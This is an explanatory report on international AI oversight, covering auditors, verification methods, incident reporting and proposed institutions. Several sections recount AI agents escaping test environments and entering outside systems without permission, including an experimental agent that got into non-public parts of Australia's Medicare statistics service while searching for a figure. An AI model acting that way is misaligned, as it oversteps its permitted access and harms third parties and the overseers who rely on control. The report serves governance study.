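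Refusing payment removes only some of the pressure on an auditor. METR depends on developers for access, and a developer that dislikes a report can choose someone else next time. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. One big difference is that a bank can't choose or remove its examiner, so the fees that many American banks pay to the agency that supervises them put less pressure on the examiner.

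Accountants also need a licence, which they can lose, but AI auditors don't need one. The AI Evaluator Forum has, however, published a standard, AEF-1, for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should work, and Transluce will use it to document its own conditions. A licence could exclude firms that have never tested a model. But if regulators introduced one now, they would have to decide which methods a competent auditor uses while evaluators are still working that out, and the rules might favour large firms that are good at paperwork.

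Legislatures face a similar choice over how far to make auditors liable for their mistakes. Investors can sue an accounting firm over a careless audit, which gives the firm a financial reason to resist pressure from its client. But an organisation funded by donations could not pay for the damage from a billion-dollar cyberattack, and insurers have little experience to help them set a premium. Full liability would probably drive out the non-profit evaluators and leave the work to companies like Accenture. A legislature could instead make auditors liable only for recklessness or lying, up to a fixed amount.

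### When the auditor is foreign

All these arrangements are between American developers and evaluators they chose. An auditor sent by a foreign government would face further obstacles. The clearest example is the American order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. A tester in London or Nairobi couldn't lawfully examine them, even if Anthropic was willing.

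The order was based on nationality, so flying the tester to San Francisco might not have helped. An American evaluator would also have had to check its employees' nationalities. If a similar order covered OpenAI's models, Apollo Research, which was founded in London, could lose some of its team halfway through a four-month assessment. The remaining staff could still read logs and interview engineers, since neither requires using the model, but they would have trouble confirming what they were told.

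The order also shows that a developer can keep a promise of access only as far as its government allows. In signing the Paris Call, Anthropic promised to support independent evaluators where appropriate, but it could truthfully tell a French auditor that the law prevented it from giving access. Friendly governments can face such limits too. In September, the White House reportedly asked for new models to be kept from British testers.

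American officials have some reason for caution. A tester who learns how to make a model find flaws in software knows something useful to an intelligence service, and some governments can compel their citizens to hand over such information. Under American export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. American law also treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as classified from the start unless officials release it, so a test of whether a model can help design one could produce a result that a foreign auditor isn't allowed to read.

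Developers worry more about trade secrets when the auditor is foreign. Anthropic already hides its architecture from METR, an American organisation whose staff have signed binding agreements. Such an agreement would be harder to enforce against an auditor in another country, especially if that country's government wanted the information for its own AI industry.

Financial regulators have had a similar dispute. For more than a decade, China prevented American inspectors from examining the firms that audit Chinese companies listed in New York, citing state secrets and sovereignty. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. Two years later China gave way, and more than thirty inspectors spent nine weeks examining audit files in Hong Kong. The European Union could put similar pressure on AI developers through its power to restrict models on its market,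 but Kenya probably couldn't, because a developer would lose little by leaving the Kenyan market.

### Letting a foreigner check without handing over secrets

A secure testing site is the most practical remedy. Researchers from METR and Redwood worked under escort at OpenAI, on company devices that never left the building, and a foreign auditor could do the same. The auditor would see the evidence but take home only an agreed report. A government could still forbid the visit, and the auditor would have to trust that the company's devices show the real model and logs.

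The developer's home government could also do the audit and share the results. An American team would have fewer problems with export rules and classified material, and Kenya could submit questions in advance, such as whether the filters work in Swahili. The Bletchley participants planned something like this in 2023. But Kenya would have to trust the American government, which may want its companies to succeed abroad and can suppress a bad result. Mixed teams would be more convincing, with two or three foreign observers who watch the tests and confirm how the auditors ran them, without reading the most dangerous answers.

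Technical methods can replace some of that trust. A developer can run a model's parameters through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and publish the string as a fingerprint. Changing a single parameter produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the model from the fingerprint. If an American auditor certifies a model with one fingerprint and the model on a server in Nairobi has another, the Kenyan government knows that the server isn't running the audited version.

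Somebody still has to confirm that the server is running that file. Some chips have a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read, and can issue a signed statement identifying the program that ran there. The developer could load its encrypted model into this area, and a foreign tester could load its encrypted questions. The tester would receive only the scores, not the model's parameters, and the developer wouldn't see the questions. Both would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is often American, and a determined attacker with physical access may be able to get around these protections.

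A zero-knowledge proof is a more ambitious approach that uses mathematics in place of the sealed chip. The developer proves that the model with the published fingerprint produced a certain score, without revealing anything else about the model. Creating such a proof takes far more computing power than running the model, which makes it expensive for the largest models.

These methods work best for claims about files and calculations. They could prove to a Kenyan official that a model scored 40% on a hacking test, but not that the developer had told the auditor about an earlier version that scored 70%. To find out about an undisclosed version, an auditor would still need to see the company's records and talk privately with the people who ran the tests.

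## How would one country learn of a serious AI incident in another?

A country would usually learn of an incident only when the developer disclosed it or the victim noticed it. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside computer systems without permission, mostly while the companies were testing the models. One of those systems belonged to the Australian government, which received its first warning 83 days later, in an email to a public inbox.

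### The breach in Australia

The agent that entered Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June was an experimental OpenAI model, meant only for internal use and running without the full safeguards of the company's public products. According to the company's account, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the agent had trouble finding the figure, it got into non-public parts of the service and continued searching there. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records.

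Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the service | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public | 83 |
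| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |

Apparently nobody knew about the breach for the first 54 days. Jose and Thomas reported that Australia's systems hadn't detected it, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. A reporting deadline wouldn't have shortened this period, because deadlines normally start when a company discovers an incident.

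OpenAI then took 29 days to send the email, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company has some reason to check before alarming a government, but the month of checking didn't produce an accurate report. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords, yet in its statement at the end of September it listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people even with partial information (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026)).

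OpenAI also had better ways to reach the government than emailing a public inbox. Sam Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*.

### How the other breaches came to light

OpenAI found the Australian breach only because it was investigating a different one. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an intruder in its systems. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. OpenAI then searched its older test runs for other victims.

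Its disclosure on 21 July also prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. The tests were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a testing firm based in Tel Aviv, had left them connected. Google and Meta had similar incidents in tests involving Irregular.

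| Developer | When it happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | Its own review, on 24 July | 30 July |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Irregular told it | 5 August |
| Google | May | Irregular told the affected developers in late July | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents, though it couldn't initially reach one of them. The other two hadn't noticed anything. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Google told its three victims. Google also notified authorities but did not say which ones (Hindustan Times, *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*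 reports that Meta described its victim only as a third-party service.

None of the three companies publicly named the countries affected. If one of the victims was a business in Brazil, Brazilian officials couldn't have learned that from these announcements.

According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google argued that it did not need to make a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. The model stopped by itself in each case, but only after getting in. Other companies could have used a warning in May, when the same fault was still affecting their tests, though Google may not have known about it then.

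A government can also cause an incident. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

There may be many more cases. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested this allegation, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. If the allegation is right, a foreign government that relied on OpenAI's announcements would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents.

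### Would any existing duty have reached Australia?

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both require developers to report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice adds deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment. The code also has a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury caused by theft of a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls |
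| Deadline | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who is told | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| Latest date for reporting the Medicare breach, if it counted | 17 August | 27 August |

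New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by an American think tank.

Either date in the last row would have been a clear improvement on 10 September. But the Medicare breach probably didn't count under either law, because nobody was hurt and the agent got around Australia's controls rather than OpenAI's. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California had decided even the Hugging Face attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. European officials could argue that the Medicare case was a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories of the code must report within five days. OpenAI could reply that the agent was an internal model it had never put on the European market.

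A report under either law would also have gone to the wrong government. California can pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government, but not to foreign governments, according to the list in the text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack. Before passing a report on, officials must strongly consider risks to trade secrets and national security. The public can't obtain the reports under the state's public records law, and the yearly summary will be anonymous, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A developer must describe the nature and date of an incident, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but the firm's list of required details doesn't specifically include the country where the harm occurred.

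SB 53 has another gap for foreign victims. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the US government. If an American agency's use of a model was lawful at home but caused a disaster abroad, the developer might not have to report it as a catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's proposed changes to SB 53 would make developers monitor models in training and testing for behavior that could get past a third party's security (Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Such monitoring could shorten a delay like the 54 days in which nobody knew. California would still need a separate rule requiring the developer to tell the third party.

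Australia plans to require AI companies to report breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to do so, and acknowledged that notification was currently at their discretion (Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would apply to every frontier company wishing to operate in Australia (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*). A regulator could impose significant penalties on companies that don't report incidents quickly, but the government hasn't set the deadline.

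National laws of this kind could work well for a country whose market developers want to sell in. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, predicts that other governments will want the same when models cause serious harm within their borders. But an agent can access servers in forty countries in an afternoon. Its developer might then owe forty reports with different definitions and deadlines, while a country without such a law might hear nothing.

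### The OECD's common report

In February 2025, the OECD published a proposed shared format that would let a developer file the same report in each country. Its 29 items, only some of them compulsory, cover when the incident happened, what harm it did and to whom, the industry involved, and what the AI system was doing. Countries can keep their own laws and still combine the reports.

The format builds on definitions that the OECD published in 2024. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, for instance to people's health, critical infrastructure, human rights or property. If the event could plausibly have led to such harm but didn't, it is an AI hazard. The Medicare breach would probably be a hazard, since the agent accessed only statistics and technical files. Countries can therefore use the format to record near misses that SB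 53 largely does not cover.

The OECD also collects incidents from news reports. This helps with studying trends, but if journalists learn of a breach three months later, their reports come too late to serve as a warning. The OECD's proposal specifies what an incident report should contain, but it doesn't require anyone to send one by a certain date or require the recipient to alert the affected country.

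### Nuclear accidents

States have had to solve this problem before, with nuclear accidents. On the morning of 28 April 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden found radioactive contamination that hadn't come from their own reactors. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, the Soviet Union announced an accident at Chernobyl.

Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material could affect safety in another country. The state where the accident happened must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send updates. Each member names a contact point that is available around the clock. Governments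 use a separate scale from 0 to 7 to explain how serious an event is, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident has no penalties, and a government can avoid reporting an accident by denying that it happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance, in amounts too small to endanger people there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied being the source, and no country has accepted responsibility.

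Europeans knew about the ruthenium anyway, because detectors pick up radiation wherever the wind carries it. An AI agent may leave traces only in its victim's records, which may not show whose model it was. Hugging Face, for example, detected its intruder but needed OpenAI to identify it. Governments also license nuclear reactors and know where they are, whereas a developer can run an experimental model for months without any government knowing it exists.

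### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, come closer to what AI needs in one respect. They have a test for events that nobody has seen before. Governments must always notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of a few diseases, such as smallpox. For anything else, they ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
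- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment. A similar test would have covered the Medicare breach, because although its effects were minor, it was certainly unusual and had already crossed a border.

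The WHO can also act on news reports and tip-offs by asking the government concerned for confirmation. The government then has 24 hours to give a first reply. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff noticed a public statement by health officials in Wuhan about cases of pneumonia. They asked China about it the next day and got an answer on 3 January, after the deadline. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues. The WHO can't fine a government or enter a country without permission.

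Countries don't always benefit from reporting promptly. South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa within days. A report also doesn't guarantee a quick response. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but the WHO didn't declare an international emergency until August.

In an outbreak, the country that has to report usually has the patients, and therefore the evidence. In the Medicare case, a private company on the other side of the Pacific had the evidence in its records. A reporting system for AI incidents modelled on the health regulations would therefore have to bind companies as well as governments. The power to use unofficial sources would also work well for AI incidents, since a victim, a testing firm and a newspaper all helped to expose the breaches of 2026.

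### Designing a warning system for AI

The Paris Call's signatories agreed only to explore whether a new warning mechanism would help. If they decide it would, they will first need to define what it covers. A definition based on harm, like SB 53's, is easy to apply but misses the early signs of trouble. The four health questions catch more but produce more false alarms. A severity scale could help by separating the decision to report an incident from the decision about how strong the warning should be. The Medicare breach, for example, might rank near the bottom of such a scale and still be reported to Canberra the same day.

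Near misses are the hardest events to define. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May, some of OpenAI's models had escaped a closed test and reached the internet, and a team inside the company had noticed. With a 15-day deadline for near misses, a report would have been due on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July. The report might have led somebody to close the gap, though it probably wouldn't have prevented the Medicare breach, which came from a different kind of task.

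A duty to report incidents should be manageable for companies if it covers only models that actually leave their test environment or get past somebody else's security. Anthropic's review found only six runs in 141,006 in which a model entered an outside system. Companies may object that they would have to report every odd thing an agent does, and a duty to report every attempt might indeed be unmanageable.

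Who should be told about an incident depends partly on the need for secrecy. A breach reveals a weakness in the victim's system, so sharing the details widely before the victim has fixed it would help attackers. The developer could warn the victim and its government immediately, then describe the incident to other countries after the weakness is fixed. That delay leaves other users of the same software exposed for longer, so the victim and its government would need a deadline for the repair.

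If all warnings had to go through the developer's home government, that government could delay or suppress them, especially if the incident involved an unreleased model that it considered a security matter. The nuclear convention leaves the decision to governments because they control the information. For AI, it would be safer to require the company to tell its own government and the affected one at the same time. If the company can't tell which country a server is in, a central office could trace the server's owner.

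Companies will hesitate to report if their reports become evidence against them. Australia's plan is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. American pilots can already report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. For AI, the protection shouldn't extend to a company that reports late or leaves out what it knows, and it shouldn't prevent victims from claiming compensation.

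Employees who report incidents that their companies don't disclose need protection. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident after a researcher resigned citing safety concerns. SB 53 protects employees who take certain concerns to the state attorney general or the federal government. An engineer who called the Australian embassy couldn't count on the same protection, even if the incident had harmed Australia. The confidential channels that governments promised in Paris would be more useful if they accepted reports from foreign employees and passed them on.

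A duty to warn affected states within 24 hours would have required OpenAI to contact Australia by 13 August, four weeks before it did. The warning would have gone to a staffed contact point, and OpenAI would have had to send an update correcting its mistake about the credentials. The warning would still have come 55 days after the breach. To shorten that delay, developers have to monitor their agents as they run. According to California's complaint, OpenAI detected another agent's escape within minutes on 20 September, but the training run continued for two hours before anyone intervened.

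## Could an international body set standards and check compliance?

No organization is yet responsible for running an international warning system for AI incidents. On 21 September 2026, two days before Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare breach, leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that might run one. The leaders want the institution to set standards for frontier AI, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

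The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatures from at most 20 countries, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Some accounts mention more than twenty countries because of the number of signatures. Besides Finland, the countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

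### The proposals of 2026

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the call. It also asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and outside evaluation, and asks governments to set common standards and share reports of serious incidents. A company can't make a test mandatory for itself, so that request also depends on governments. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the leaders created no agency and defined no thresholds. Governments had already failed to agree on thresholds after Seoul, and without thresholds nobody can say when to convene a meeting.

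Several other proposals appeared in the same months.

| Proposal | Who made it | What it would add | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution for frontier AI | 20 countries and the European Commission | Standards, verification, emergency meetings | Thresholds, powers, money |
| Risk management framework | António Guterres, UN secretary-general | A procedure shared by many countries, with independent oversight | Who would oversee whom |
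| Technology stability board | Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister | A board to regulate AI | Members and powers |
| Frontier AI standards | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Comparable test evidence, checks on compliance, incident reports | Which body would maintain them |
| Manchester Compact | Britain | Principles agreed by the G20 group of large economies | The text |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China | Cooperation on AI and its governance | Whether it will set safety rules |

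Guterres asked the leading AI countries to share information about new risks and to cooperate on testing, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, dpa-AFX reported. The panel assesses evidence, but neither it nor the dialogue can make a company hand over a model. Guterres is about to leave office at what *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls a critical moment for AI governance.

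Carney has said little in public about the technology stability board beyond its name, which Karadeglija mentions in passing. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board coordinates national financial authorities and reviews how its members apply agreed standards, but it can't make law. Its current chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers in August that many countries had no protocols for managing the release of advanced AI models, according to *Bank of England governor warns advanced AI could pose risks* (Dayanc, 2026).

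Altman argued for common standards at the UN Security Council on 23 September. The standards would measure what models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance, according to IT之家's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*. Each government would decide how to put them into law. Altman also said that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe was unacceptable, a firmer figure than developers' safety frameworks usually contain. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for common tests and an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons at the same meeting, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

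Of all these plans, Britain's has the clearest timetable. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree the Manchester Compact at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four principles:

- people can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in
- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
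- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until the 2027 summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reported that Burnham's model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when small G20 working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied. But in 2008 every member was already losing money. The G20 also works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so a compact that both accept may be very general. The other members could go ahead without a reluctant one, as they did in Johannesburg in 2025, when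 they adopted a declaration despite an American boycott.

### Three ways to check

A standard without checks would be another voluntary pledge. Researchers have borrowed three systems of checking from other fields.

| | Certification | Peer review | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing example | Civil aviation | Money laundering | Nuclear material |
| What the checkers examine | National regulators | A country's laws and their results | Chips, models and training records |
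| Who checks | The organisation's assessors | Experts from other governments | A permanent staff of inspectors |
| What follows a failure | Other countries restrict trade | The country goes on a public list | A report to member states, then perhaps sanctions |
| Main difficulty with AI | Few countries could afford to restrict American products | Nobody yet has a reason to react to the list | The leading powers would have to let inspectors in |

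### Certifying a country's regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries, not companies or models. Suppose its members agree that outside testers must check every frontier model's hacking skills before release. Canada then passes a law requiring this and gives a regulator the power to license developers. The organisation's assessors would visit Ottawa to review the regulator's work, without testing any models themselves. They would check whether the law covers every frontier developer, whether the regulator has enough qualified staff, and what it did about the last five releases.

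If Canada passes, its developers can sell to the other members. If it fails, the members can ban imports of Canadian AI products and even of goods made with Canadian AI. They can also stop selling advanced chips to Canada.

Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets minimum standards, and national authorities license airlines and pilots. The organization audits those authorities, but the serious penalties come from governments with large markets. In May 2021, American regulators downgraded Mexico's safety rating because its aviation authority fell short of the international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. Mexico changed its laws and regained its earlier rating in September 2023.

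The main attraction of this approach for AI is confidentiality. Canadian officials would see the sensitive test results, and foreign assessors could examine the regulator without seeing the model. The trade penalty would be harder to apply to AI than to aviation, because an aircraft has to land somewhere, while a Kenyan business can reach an uncertified model through a server in a third country. Banning goods made with AI would be harder still, since nobody can tell by looking at a product whether a model helped design it. The penalty could also hurt the country imposing it. The United States could restrict Mexican flights with little harm to itself, but few countries could do without American AI for two years.

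### Reviewing one another

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no power to fine anyone. Experts from several governments read a country's laws, then visit to question its police, banks and regulators. They grade the laws separately from the results, so a country with perfect laws but no prosecutions does badly. The members discuss and publish the report. A country with serious failings gets a plan of action and a place on a public "grey list". The worst cases go on a "black list", and the members ask every country to take precautions against them.

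Being on the grey list hurts a country because banks ask more questions about transfers there or stop dealing with it. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that listing reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its national income.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) includes the task force among the precedents for a body that would set AI standards and monitor compliance. Under such a system, specialists from Norway, Singapore and Kenya might review Canada, asking how many models its regulator had tested, how often the tests found a problem, and whether any release was delayed as a result. This is the easiest of the three to start because governments would not need a treaty.

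IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD and G20 official, cites the task force as evidence that governments can build an institution quickly when they want to. They can, but the task force didn't publish its first list of uncooperative countries until 2000, eleven years after it began. Aviation took much longer. Countries signed a convention in 1944, but audits of national authorities became compulsory only in 1999.

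An AI list would also need users who stand to lose something if they ignore it. Banks fear fines if they handle dirty money. A hospital that buys a model from a listed country has no comparable worry at present, but that could change if its insurer charged more for such purchases or a law barred public bodies from making them.

The lists have also been applied unevenly. Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates have all been on the grey list. The United States never has, although reviewers in 2016 gave it the lowest possible grade for its rules on revealing who owns a company. This is partly because its results in other areas were much better. But a system of AI reviews would have to be strictest with the United States and China, which are the hardest countries to embarrass.

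### Sending inspectors

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). OpenAI's leaders made the same comparison in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) and suggested that an international authority should inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and limit how companies use the models.

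Countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors weigh it, seal containers and install cameras. The inspectors aim to notice within about a month if eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, goes missing. If a country cheats, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

A model has no weight, and somebody can copy its parameters without anything going missing. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, therefore proposed watching the chips that train the models:

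1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that inspectors know where they all are.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of the training data and settings.
4. Inspectors take snapshots from a random sample of chips and rerun short pieces of the training, to check that the developer's record really produces those snapshots.

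Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss every chip used in the run is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So a fairly small team could catch the run, provided that the chips store accurate snapshots and the developer hasn't hidden any chips in a building the inspectors don't know about.

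The method would become less effective as training became more efficient. If the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in three years, and far more companies and governments could hide one. Inspectors would also have to see details that Anthropic won't show even to METR.

The political obstacles are greater than the technical ones. North Korea expelled its nuclear inspectors in 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next year and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The five permanent members of the Security Council can each veto any penalty. They are also the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, and they accept inspections only at sites they choose. A similar exemption for AI would leave out the United States and China, which develop most of the models worth inspecting.

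### Why the United States refuses

The American government rejects all of this in principle. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance" (Anews, *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence*, 2026).

Kratsios's main reason was sovereignty. He argued that Americans' representatives would regulate on their behalf and that other countries should do the same for their own people. He also argued that the United States had already acted to keep the technology safe, so there was no reason to pause it or constrain it from outside. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* lists his examples, which include testing with developers and clearinghouses where companies coordinate fixes for software vulnerabilities. Telegraph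 India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that in February he had objected to bureaucracy and central control because he thought they would hold back the adoption of AI. President Trump's reason is that the United States is in a race with China, which he says it has to win.

Sovereignty is a good argument against international inspectors, but a much weaker one against certification, where each country writes and enforces its own law, as Kratsios recommends. The United States takes part in that system for aviation and applies it strictly to other countries. National rules also don't settle what happens when the harm is abroad. Australia's elected representatives, for example, had no say in how OpenAI monitored an agent running inside the company.

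It is also unclear whether the existing American effort is sufficient. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American testing institute's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's. Fortune (2026) reported that staff from several AI companies asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop tools that would let the world set the pace of AI development.

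American officials are open to some agreements. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes a narrow deal with China on AI incidents; the deal emerged in the same week as Kratsios's speech. The United States may be willing to exchange promises with a rival as long as no institution has authority over both countries.

### China's own organisation

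China has gone furthest in founding an international AI body. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a year after China first proposed it. The founding members include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". None of the aims Xinhua lists involves testing models or checking companies.

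According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South and offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. As stated, these requests are close to what Finland and Norway want.

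China still didn't sign their call, and its position on verification is less clear. Its companies' joint pledges contain no rule for stopping. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported that Xi has also objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI, at a time when the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. Beijing would probably see a certification scheme that withheld chips from countries that failed as the same restrictions, backed by more governments.

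The two camps may not stay separate. Kazakhstan signed both the Shanghai agreement and the September call. If the Shanghai organisation adopts safety tests, countries in both camps could press for its tests to match the other camp's. The danger is that each camp certifies its own developers under its own rules, leaving governments between them to choose which certificate to believe.

### Safety rules as a way to keep others out

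Many poorer countries worry instead about being shut out. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that he took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar remarks. Nigeria's vice president refused to surrender the country's technological future to "paranoia". Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted every state to help shape the rules, and India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

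The American order barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models gives them some grounds for suspicion. IPS Journal noted that the only speakers from the Global South at the Security Council were government representatives.

Safety rules can also unintentionally exclude small developers, because complying costs about the same for everyone. Suppose the required tests and audits cost $20 million per model. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that makes $10 billion, but a full year's revenue for a start-up in Lagos that makes $20 million. Rules that apply only to frontier models would spare the start-up for now, but it would have to pay as soon as it began to catch up. A public fund could cover the cost, or government institutes could do the tests for free.

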